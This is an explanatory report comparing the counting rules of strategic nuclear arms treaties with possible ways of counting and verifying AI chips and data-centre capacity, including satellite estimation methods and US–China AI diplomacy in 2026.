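# Counting rules in strategic arms treaties as models for AI chip accounting

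## What the strategic arms treaties limited, and what a limit on AI chips would have to count

Counting rules are the parts of an arms control treaty that determine which objects count toward its limits and how much each one counts for. The most detailed ones come from the treaties on strategic nuclear arms, the long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) could use to strike each other's territory. A limit such as "1,600 missiles and bombers" needs rules for whether to count a missile in a repair shop, an empty silo, or a bomber that now carries only conventional bombs. Negotiators spent much of their effort on such cases. In the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, the text of the 1991 agreement, the article that sets the numbers takes up less than two pages, while the article on how to count takes up more than seven.

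Some AI governance researchers study the strategic arms treaties as precedents for international rules on AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. No treaty limiting AI chips exists. Anyone drafting one would face the same problems as the missile negotiators, starting with what unit to count.

### The weapons and the treaties

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts to its target. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from land, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are launched from the sea. The silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile is called its launcher. The warhead, the part that explodes, sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. A re-entry vehicle can hold only one warhead, as the Arms Control Association's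 *New START at a Glance* explains, so inspectors can count warheads by counting re-entry vehicles. Many missiles carry several re-entry vehicles, each with its own target, which are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The same arsenals include heavy bombers, which are long-range aircraft armed with bombs or cruise missiles.

A ceiling can therefore fall on launchers, missiles, bombers or warheads, and the negotiators chose differently from one treaty to the next.

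| Treaty | Status | Unit counted | Central limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Signed 1972, for five years | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs | No new fixed ICBM launchers; at most 710 submarine launchers for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never ratified | Launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 for each side, falling to 2,250 |
| START I | Signed 1991, in force 1994–2009 | Deployed missiles with their launchers, and deployed heavy bombers; attributed warheads | 1,600 delivery systems; 6,000 warheads |
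| New START | Signed 2010, in force from 2011 to 5 February 2026 | Deployed missiles and bombers; deployed warheads; launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 700; 1,550; 800 |

The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers, which satellites could see, but did not limit warheads, so both sides could keep adding warheads to each missile. SALT II counted bombers and launchers toward one total and set lower ceilings within it for launchers of MIRV missiles. The US Senate never voted on SALT II, because President Carter asked for a delay after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

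START I (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by assigning each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, regardless of how many a given missile carried. Of the 6,000, no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, 1,100 on land-based missiles with mobile launchers and 1,540 on "heavy" ICBMs, the largest class. The treaty also capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes. Throw-weight is roughly the payload that a missile can send toward its targets. Both countries had seven years to comply, with delivery systems limited to 2,100 after 36 months, 1,900 after 60 and 1,600 after 84.

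New START kept the seven-year period and changed the units. Its limit of 1,550 covered the re-entry vehicles actually on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber. Its limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, including test launchers and missile submarines in overhaul, so that neither side could keep a large reserve of empty launchers and fill them in a crisis. The treaty did not limit missiles in storage, but each side had to declare where it kept them.

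Comparing the limits across treaties is risky because the units changed. The Arms Control Association puts New START's warhead ceiling 74 percent below START I's. That figure is correct, but part of the drop comes from a change in counting rules. A US bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles normally counted as ten warheads under START I and as one under New START, with no change to the aircraft.

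The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 (SORT, also known as the Moscow Treaty), which came between these two treaties, capped warheads at 2,200 and did not cover launchers. It is a useful negative example because the two governments never agreed on how to count warheads, and Russia left the bomber weapons in its storage sites out of its total.

### How each side checked the other

"National technical means" is the treaties' phrase for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that under some of the treaties, including SALT I and SORT, the two states relied only on satellites and, presumably, spies. SALT I protected this method by barring each side from interfering with the other's satellites and from deliberately hiding things from them.

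START I and New START added data exchange. Each side gave the other a database of the numbers, types and locations of its treaty-limited items, then sent notifications when those items moved or changed. Under New START, every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia also had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and again when it reached its destination, so the United States knew when and where to look with its satellites.

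Inspectors checked the declarations on site. New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten could be at bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and bombers, and the other eight at sites that could hold only non-deployed systems. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which the host could cover to protect secrets as long as they could still be counted. Ten visits a year is a small sample of a force of several hundred missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association describes the purpose as deterrence, since a commander who loads an extra warhead can't know which missile the inspectors will pick.

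The methods depend on each other. A satellite cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, and an inspector with ten visits needs a declaration to check. Together they seem to have worked. Baker finds no known major failure in the systems for START I, New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, though a violation that nobody caught would not appear in the record.

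His evidence on nuclear non-proliferation is less comforting. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency long concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes behind those facilities all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb, and the agency later obtained stronger powers. Chips look more like that case than like missiles in silos, because they have mostly civilian uses and private owners, and the hard problem for inspectors is finding undeclared chips.

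### What an AI chip is, and how to measure one

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work in training or running an AI model. A designer such as NVIDIA sends its designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then joins each chip to stacks of fast memory. Server makers mount the chips on boards, often eight to a server, and ship the servers to data centres, where thousands of chips can work on one job.

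Chips differ in speed far more than two missiles of one class differ in anything, so a bare count of chips would say little. The US Commerce Department uses a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP) in deciding which chips need an export licence:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation is one multiplication and one addition, and the factor of 2 counts them separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. Most AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels that difference, so a manufacturer cannot change the score much by quoting speed in a different format. If the results still differ, the highest one applies. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, and manufacturers advertise the doubled speed this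 allows, but the formula uses the "non-sparse" rate, which excludes that gain.

The SXM version of NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a peak rate of 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing another chip's TPP by that number gives its size in H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's older A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and the newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is about 2.3. A thousand B200s therefore have about seven times the computing speed of a thousand A100s.

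A limit on AI chips could count the chips themselves or what they can deliver, and START I's two main ceilings differed in the same way. The closest treaty analogue to a cap in H100-equivalents is the limit on throw-weight, which applied to the total capacity of a force, however its owner divided that capacity among missiles.

But TPP measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, which often determines how fast a large model runs in practice. NVIDIA's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but roughly three-quarters more memory. Under a cap in H100-equivalents measured by TPP, a country could replace every H100 with an H200 without changing its total.

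### Who has proposed counting chips

Baker examines whether states could verify a treaty on AI at all. He considers only rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips, and only verification through mechanisms built into the chips. He concludes that if states prepare, the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to a size that nuclear arms control has managed before. He asks them to develop inspection methods that protect the chip owner's secrets at an acceptable price, and to set up an early, incomplete verification system that they could expand quickly once they wanted to. The second recommendation draws on the history of nuclear arms control, where every strong verification system grew out of a weaker one. An appendix sketches how inspectors might verify accounts of AI chips, covering chips diverted to or hosted at undeclared sites and tampering at known sites. Baker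 labels this sketch a hypothetical, not a policy suggestion.

He acknowledged that the analogy is weakest on motivation. States accepted intrusive inspections because they feared nuclear war, but in 2023 AI security was a much lower priority for them. He thought this difference might narrow as the risks of AI became more pressing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a much more ambitious plan. It is a complete draft treaty that would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and believe that such AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The United States and China would lead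 a coalition open to all states and would be the first members of its Executive Council.

The draft puts its ceilings on training runs. It measures them in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic, and sorts them by size:

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, prohibited
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring
- below 10²² FLOP, free

These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the prohibition threshold.

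Governments would check compliance with a limit on training by tracking chips. At half its rated 16-bit speed, one H100 would need about 64 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand of them would need a little over three weeks. Finishing a large training run in a reasonable time therefore takes a large group of chips, and a government that knows where all the large groups are and what work they are doing can find the run. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave production and bring them into monitored facilities. It would ban clusters above 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. All the arms treaties' methods have counterparts on that list, but satellites would matter somewhat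 less for chips than for arms, and sales records would matter more.

This plan needs an inventory of chips more than it needs a maximum. A ceiling on the total each country may own, like START I's limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles, would be a different instrument, constructed by analogy with the arms treaties. Technical progress would weaken both far more than it weakened missile treaties. Researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a fixed number of chips can produce more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, probably its most contentious part. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

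### Where things stood at the start of December 2026

No limit on AI chips is in force, and the strategic arms limits that could serve as a model have lapsed. Russia suspended its implementation of New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. According to Antena 3's *„Prietenii” dictatori, potențialul AI și alte concluzii ale vizitei lui Trump*, a Romanian version of a CNN report, President Trump wants a new nuclear accord with Russia and China and admits it will be hard to get. He met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement covered nuclear risk reduction among other subjects, according to The Korea Times' *US is not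 pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

For chips there are only export controls, which Washington sets alone. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced NVIDIA chip China could buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Such controls restrict what a rival can buy, but they don't limit how many chips either country owns or count the chips China makes for itself.

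At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular AI dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Chip limits are not among the subjects either side has previewed. Bessent spoke of methods for testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected talks on grading risks, reporting incidents and a wider framework for AI governance.

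Even the incident channel raises a small counting problem. The governments would have to agree on a threshold above which an event requires notification, the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, and each would first need a domestic system that makes its own companies report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

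Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The official dialogue is separate and is led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who chaired its first round in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date of the second round as the 27th, evidently of November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article about what the dialogue should take up next, still listed the meeting as due that month. Whether the two delegations met is unconfirmed.

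## Counting visible infrastructure instead of the weapons or chips themselves

Washington and Beijing have no arrangement for inspecting each other's AI facilities, so a counting rule that needs no inspectors is the natural one to try first. SALT I had such a rule. It capped silos and submarine tubes, which each side could photograph from orbit, and left missiles and warheads uncounted because neither side could see them from outside.

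Missile launchers are easier to count than missiles or warheads. A silo is a concrete shaft tens of metres deep that takes months to dig in open country and can't be moved. Few shipyards can build a missile submarine, and the finished boat has a hatch on its deck for each launch tube. Missiles are easier to hide because a factory can build and store them under a roof. Warheads are harder still to count, because a closed silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one or ten. Launchers also mattered militarily, because a country with a thousand silos and three thousand missiles could fire only a thousand of them at once.

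### What the 1972 freeze covered

The *Interim Agreement* barred both countries from starting work on new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but gave no total for them. By the American count, the freeze left the United States with 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union with an estimated 1,618, some of them unfinished. Each side could complete the silos it was actively building on the day of signature.

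For submarines, a protocol did set numbers, allowing the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Every launcher above a baseline of 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union had to replace an older one. The Soviet baseline included launchers still under construction. To reach its ceiling, the Soviet Union would have to scrap 210 old launchers, and the United States 54. Demolition had to begin when the replacement submarine started its sea trials, so old and new launchers could overlap only briefly.

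The freeze did not cover missiles on trucks or trains. The American delegation had proposed banning them, but it withdrew the proposal and announced that it would regard any deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Missiles on trucks are harder to monitor by satellite than silos because they move and have to be found again for each check.

Article V protected the counting by barring both interference with national technical means and "deliberate concealment measures". The ban on concealment did not require either country to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. This evidently worried the Americans, who stated for the record that they considered the article particularly important for submarines in fitting-out yards and at their berths.

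### More warheads in the same silos

The agreement let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, and it did not mention warheads. The United States was already replacing single-warhead Minuteman missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three, and fitting its submarines with the Poseidon, which carried about ten.

The data the two governments exchanged when they signed SALT II in June 1979 show how many launchers had come to hold missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The United States still had 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine tubes, the same as in 1972, but 550 of the silos and 496 of the tubes now held such missiles. At three warheads per silo and ten per tube, those 1,046 launchers accounted for about 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union had no such missiles in service in 1972. By 1979 it had 608 silos and 144 tubes for them, and its main land-based types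 carried up to four, six or ten warheads. Its total of ICBM launchers fell to 1,398 over the same years because it had traded old silos for submarine tubes.

Rough American estimates from the period, which include bomber weapons, show the US total rising from 5,700 warheads in 1972 to 9,200 at the start of 1979, and the Soviet total rising from 2,500 to 5,000. The freeze didn't cause all of this growth, since American deployment of multiple warheads began in 1970 and the Pentagon had planned it well before that. But the freeze did nothing to stop it, and once silos were scarce, adding warheads was the obvious way to get more firepower from each one.

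The negotiators had tried to limit what a silo could hold by agreeing that its dimensions would grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. They could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the Americans published their own definition, which the Soviets never accepted. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried up to six warheads.

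### Working out the chips from the cooling

A chip treaty modelled on SALT I could cap the electrical capacity of each country's data centres without counting the chips inside. A powered server slot is a closer counterpart to a missile launcher, but satellites cannot detect one, so the treaty would have to use the building and its equipment as a proxy.

The research institute Epoch AI already estimates chips this way for its public database. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features seen together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the walls or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

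IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overheads)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling. The analysts usually infer the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which their model estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure. Elsewhere the model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, though the analysts tuned it partly on those references. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the type of equipment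 causes larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

The method also works in China, where analysts have fewer permits to read. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The analysts took coloured streaks in the satellite images, which moving fan blades produce, as evidence that buildings there were running, and in one case they relied on the cars parked outside. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they estimated the cooling capacity of four buildings at 286 MW and compared it with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. The three independent figures are within about a third of each other, which is decent agreement for work based on satellite images.

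A treaty would need both governments to interpret satellite images in the same way. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch's published method focuses on the energy calculation and does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

The method does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. If negotiators copied Article V of SALT I word for word, Amazon could keep building this way, because the design is a current construction practice and not a deliberate concealment measure. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space. A treaty could also require visible cooling on new sites, which would go further than SALT I.

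### How much of the world's stock this finds

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well various methods would enforce an AI agreement and uses Epoch's data to judge detection. It reports that Epoch had identified the facilities housing 15 percent of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them.

The 15 percent figure needs correcting. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it refers to 13 large American data centres that hold 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. It is a share of computing speed, measured against an earlier and smaller total than the 20.2 million. That total is probably in H100-equivalents too, since *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

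Coverage has since roughly tripled. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its 86 sites held 44 percent of global AI computing capacity. The estimate for 6 November was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent, and the database now holds 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch is a private institute that uses commercial images, and it concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. An intelligence agency should be better at finding buildings, though it could not rely on a rival's permits and press releases the way Epoch relies on American ones.

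The owners of AI chips are easier to find than the buildings that house them. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so their purchase records cover most of it. Of the 4.5 million units that Koopmanschap and Barten list as untraced, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

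But these sales figures have gaps too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and omits the manufacturers' unsold stock. It also counts chips when the manufacturer delivers them, which can be months before anyone switches them on. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, and the other four million were in boxes, in transit or on half-finished server racks, where they needed no cooling. A count of buildings misses all four million, as SALT I missed missiles in storage.

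### Where detection fails

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The reason is again cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and just 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a bank of cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small. A 1 MW site, with about 1,000 H100-equivalents, can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

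The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin because it comes from one open research project, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this reliance on a single analysis and say that a determined agency might find smaller sites. They also assume that nobody is hiding data centres. If someone were, they think inspectors could not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

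Satellite detection might be good enough for a cap on a country's total computing capacity. A state hiding a million H100-equivalents in facilities just under the detection threshold would need at least a hundred sites, each with its own staff, power supply and chip deliveries. But satellite detection is far too coarse for a ban on large training runs. Running at half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take less than two and a half days to reach the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues want to prohibit. Their limit on unmonitored clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find.

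### One hundred megawatts with two generations of chip

Suppose a treaty allows a site 100 MW of IT power, and satellites confirm that it has no more. Its owner first fills it with H100s. An eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kW by NVIDIA's specification, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch adds 14 percent for networking and other equipment, which brings the total to 1.45 kW per chip. The site can run about 69,000 H100s, so its computing speed is about that many H100-equivalents.

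The owner later replaces them with chips from NVIDIA's GB200 servers. Each chip is rated at 1.2 kW, which Epoch multiplies by 1.74 to account for everything around it, giving 2.09 kW. The site can now power only 48,000 chips, almost a third fewer than before. But each performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the total rises to about 120,000 H100-equivalents. The site is now 1.7 times as fast on the same power, and its cooling towers would look the same in satellite images.

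Epoch AI's estimates for real sites are close to these results. According to its data, which Globaia republishes, an older xAI site in Atlanta runs mostly on H100s. Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* cites Elon Musk's statement that 110,000 GB200 chips were operating there. The last row of the table uses the forecast in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

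| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Scaled to 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI QTS Atlanta | H100, some A100 | 17.3 MW | 11,470 | 66,000 |
| Colossus 2 | GB200 generation | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 118,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| Google Omaha, forecast for late 2028 | several generations of Google's TPU | 395 MW | 904,000 | 229,000 |

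The agreement isn't independent proof, because Epoch often calculates a site's computing speed from its power and an assumed chip type. That assumption matters a lot, since computing speed per megawatt differs by a factor of 2.5 between Horinger and Colossus 2, well beyond the usual error in measuring power.

A fixed cap on power would limit computing less each year as chips became more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the record for power in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing speed per watt at the largest sites grows by about 40 percent a year. Over five years, the term of SALT I, that growth would allow nearly six times the computing under an unchanged cap, which is comparable to putting six warheads on a missile that used to carry one. The extrapolation is crude, but even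 half that growth would make the original cap meaningless. To hold the 100 MW site at its original 69,000 H100-equivalents, the treaty would have to cut its power allowance to about 57 MW when the GB200s arrived. SALT I had no such provision, and owners would resist having to switch off part of a building whenever they bought better chips.

Equal power caps would also favor the United States. With its present chips, China would get about 40 percent of the American computing speed from the same power, according to Xataka, so Beijing could reasonably ask for more megawatts. The United States similarly accepted a higher number of Soviet launchers in SALT I, partly because it was ahead in multiple warheads. That lead had narrowed by 1979, when the Soviet Union had 752 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads and the United States had 1,046, but the agreement had preserved the Soviet advantage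 in total launchers.

### Data centres that do other work

Unlike a silo, which has one purpose, a data centre may handle e-mail, bank payments or films, and a cap on its electrical power would restrict all of these uses. If the treaty exempted ordinary data centres, a government could run AI chips in a building it had declared as an ordinary data centre.

The usual reply is that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones because AI servers need much more cooling. Horinger supports this, since only two of its three zones have the cooling capacity that Epoch associates with AI work, and Epoch can therefore leave the third out of its estimate. A company that moved AI chips into an ordinary data centre would also normally have to add chillers, which satellites could see. Amazon's buildings are an exception.

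Cryptocurrency mines are a harder case because electricity records can't distinguish them from AI data centres. Both draw a large, steady load day and night. The United States alone has 137 known mines, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the findings with other evidence. That is sensible, but for a disputed building, confirmation would often require a visit, so the rule would no longer work without inspectors.

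Another version of the objection is that AI chips themselves spend much of their time on work that worries nobody. Meta and Google use theirs to rank adverts and recommend videos, among other things, and Epoch AI cannot tell how much of their capacity goes to such work and how much to developing new models. This matters less for a cap on capacity than it seems, because many of the chips that rank adverts this week could train a model next week. SALT I likewise counted a launcher whether or not it had a missile in it, because it could have one later. However, companies would have to give up permitted uses to stay under the cap, which no one had to do with silos.

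## Counting every unit of a type at the type's maximum capability

Satellites can usually identify the type of a closed missile silo, but not how many warheads it holds. SALT II therefore used a type rule, which counts every unit of a type alike, usually at the highest capability any unit of that type has shown. Once the Soviet Union had launched a multiple-warhead missile from one design of silo, every silo of that design counted as a launcher for multiple-warhead missiles. START I applied the same idea to missiles, assigning each type a number of warheads. A chip treaty could apply it to processors, which manufacturers mostly sell as standard models with a published top speed.

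### One test counts for the whole type

SALT II set an overall ceiling of 2,250 and three lower ceilings within it. It allowed no more than 1,320 launchers of MIRV missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined. No more than 1,200 of these could be MIRV launchers, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be land-based. Each government therefore had to know which of the other's launchers counted as MIRV launchers.

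The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) applies this rule in two steps. A missile type counted as MIRVed if its owner had ever flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if it had also flown with one. All four Soviet types on the treaty's list had flown both ways. If any launcher of a given type had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, except test and training launchers.

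SALT II also barred both countries from testing or deploying an existing ICBM type with more re-entry vehicles than it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. Each type's known maximum at signature would therefore remain its maximum while the treaty lasted.

### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The rule caused trouble at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told Secretary of State Kissinger in autumn 1976 that Soviet negotiators would count all their launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRV launchers, except at these two fields. The fields had 180 silos of the kind that the Americans associated with the SS-19. Some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which was not a MIRV missile, but American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each. The Soviets said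 that more than half the silos held non-MIRV missiles. If so, the type rule would misclassify at least 91 silos. Under that rule, the two fields would use up more than a fifth of the 820.

President Carter raised the fields with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in September 1977. According to the Soviet minutes, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Gromyko listed the type rule among his country's concessions. He said that if the Soviet Union had tested a missile "even once" with MIRVs, all missiles of that type would count. Carter answered that the concession was not one-sided, because without the rule somebody would have to check every missile.

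Gromyko conceded on the two fields a few days later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he called the issue "artificially contrived" and insisted that American satellites could see the features that distinguished MIRV silos. But he agreed to count all the launchers at both fields, described the decision as painful, and linked it to Carter's assurance that the Soviet Union could fit MIRVs to its heavy missiles without a separate limit. His claim about the satellites is hard to reconcile with Iklé's memo. American analysts could evidently recognise the silo type, but they could not tell from it which missile was inside.

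SALT II named both fields and counted all their launchers as MIRV launchers. To prevent similar cases, it required launchers built or converted later to show from the outside whether they were for MIRV missiles. Construction programmes already under way were exempt.

### Warhead numbers under START I

A ceiling of 6,000 warheads required more than two classes. Article III of the treaty, as published by the U.S. Department of State, assigns each existing missile type the number of warheads that the two governments had agreed in a Memorandum of Understanding. Bombers also had agreed numbers, under looser rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each re-entry vehicle generally counted as one warhead, but an agreed statement exempted the Soviet SS-11 from this rule.

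New types had no agreed number, so START I counted each as carrying the maximum number of re-entry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it. The front section of a MIRV missile aims and releases its re-entry vehicles one after another, so a country could cheat by rehearsing ten releases while releasing only six. To prevent this, START I counted both the re-entry vehicles released in a flight and the dispensing manoeuvres that released nothing, which gave such a missile a count of ten. Manoeuvres to release decoys did not count if they differed from those used for re-entry vehicles.

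A country could also test a large missile with a small load, leaving room to add warheads later. START I dealt with this by setting a minimum, known as the 40 percent rule:

Minimum number of warheads = 0.40 × accountable throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on the type, rounded down

A separate protocol laid down how to determine each type's accountable throw-weight, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains. Suppose a new missile has an accountable throw-weight of 4,100 kg, and its owner has tested it with six re-entry vehicles, the lightest weighing 200 kg. Forty percent of 4,100 is 1,640, and 1,640 divided by 200 is 8.2. Every missile of the type counts as at least eight warheads, although nobody has seen one carry more than six. Had the owner tested it with ten, it would count as ten, because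 the formula only sets a minimum. (The treaty's wording is "the nearest integer that is smaller than the result", so on a literal reading a throw-weight of 4,000 kg, which gives exactly 8, would produce a minimum of seven.)

The percentage is well below 100 because throw-weight also includes the dispensing mechanism and any decoys. In the example, the six re-entry vehicles make up only 29 percent of the throw-weight, which is low enough to suggest that the missile could carry more of them.

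The rule applied to new types with a single re-entry vehicle and to new types that reused an existing multiple-warhead front section design. If the front section was fundamentally new, the treaty's joint commission had to agree on whether the formula applied, and until it did, the number from flight tests was used. Each country could have only two such types.

### Credit for carrying fewer warheads

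Counting at the maximum gives a country no credit for loading fewer warheads than a missile can carry. START I therefore let each side lower the number attributed to some existing types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total at any one time. The United States could do this for the Minuteman III and two other types. Reducing 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one would have used 1,000 of the 1,250. For the two other types, the limits were 500 warheads in total and four per missile.

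The conditions were strict because a country could otherwise put the warheads back. For every reduced Minuteman III, and for any other missile that lost more than two warheads, the owner had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles and fit a new one. An ICBM base could not hold missiles of the same type with different attributed numbers, so inspectors would know from the location how many warheads to expect. A country also could not make up the loss with a new design. If it had cut an ICBM type from ten warheads to six, it could not give a new type of ICBM more than six.

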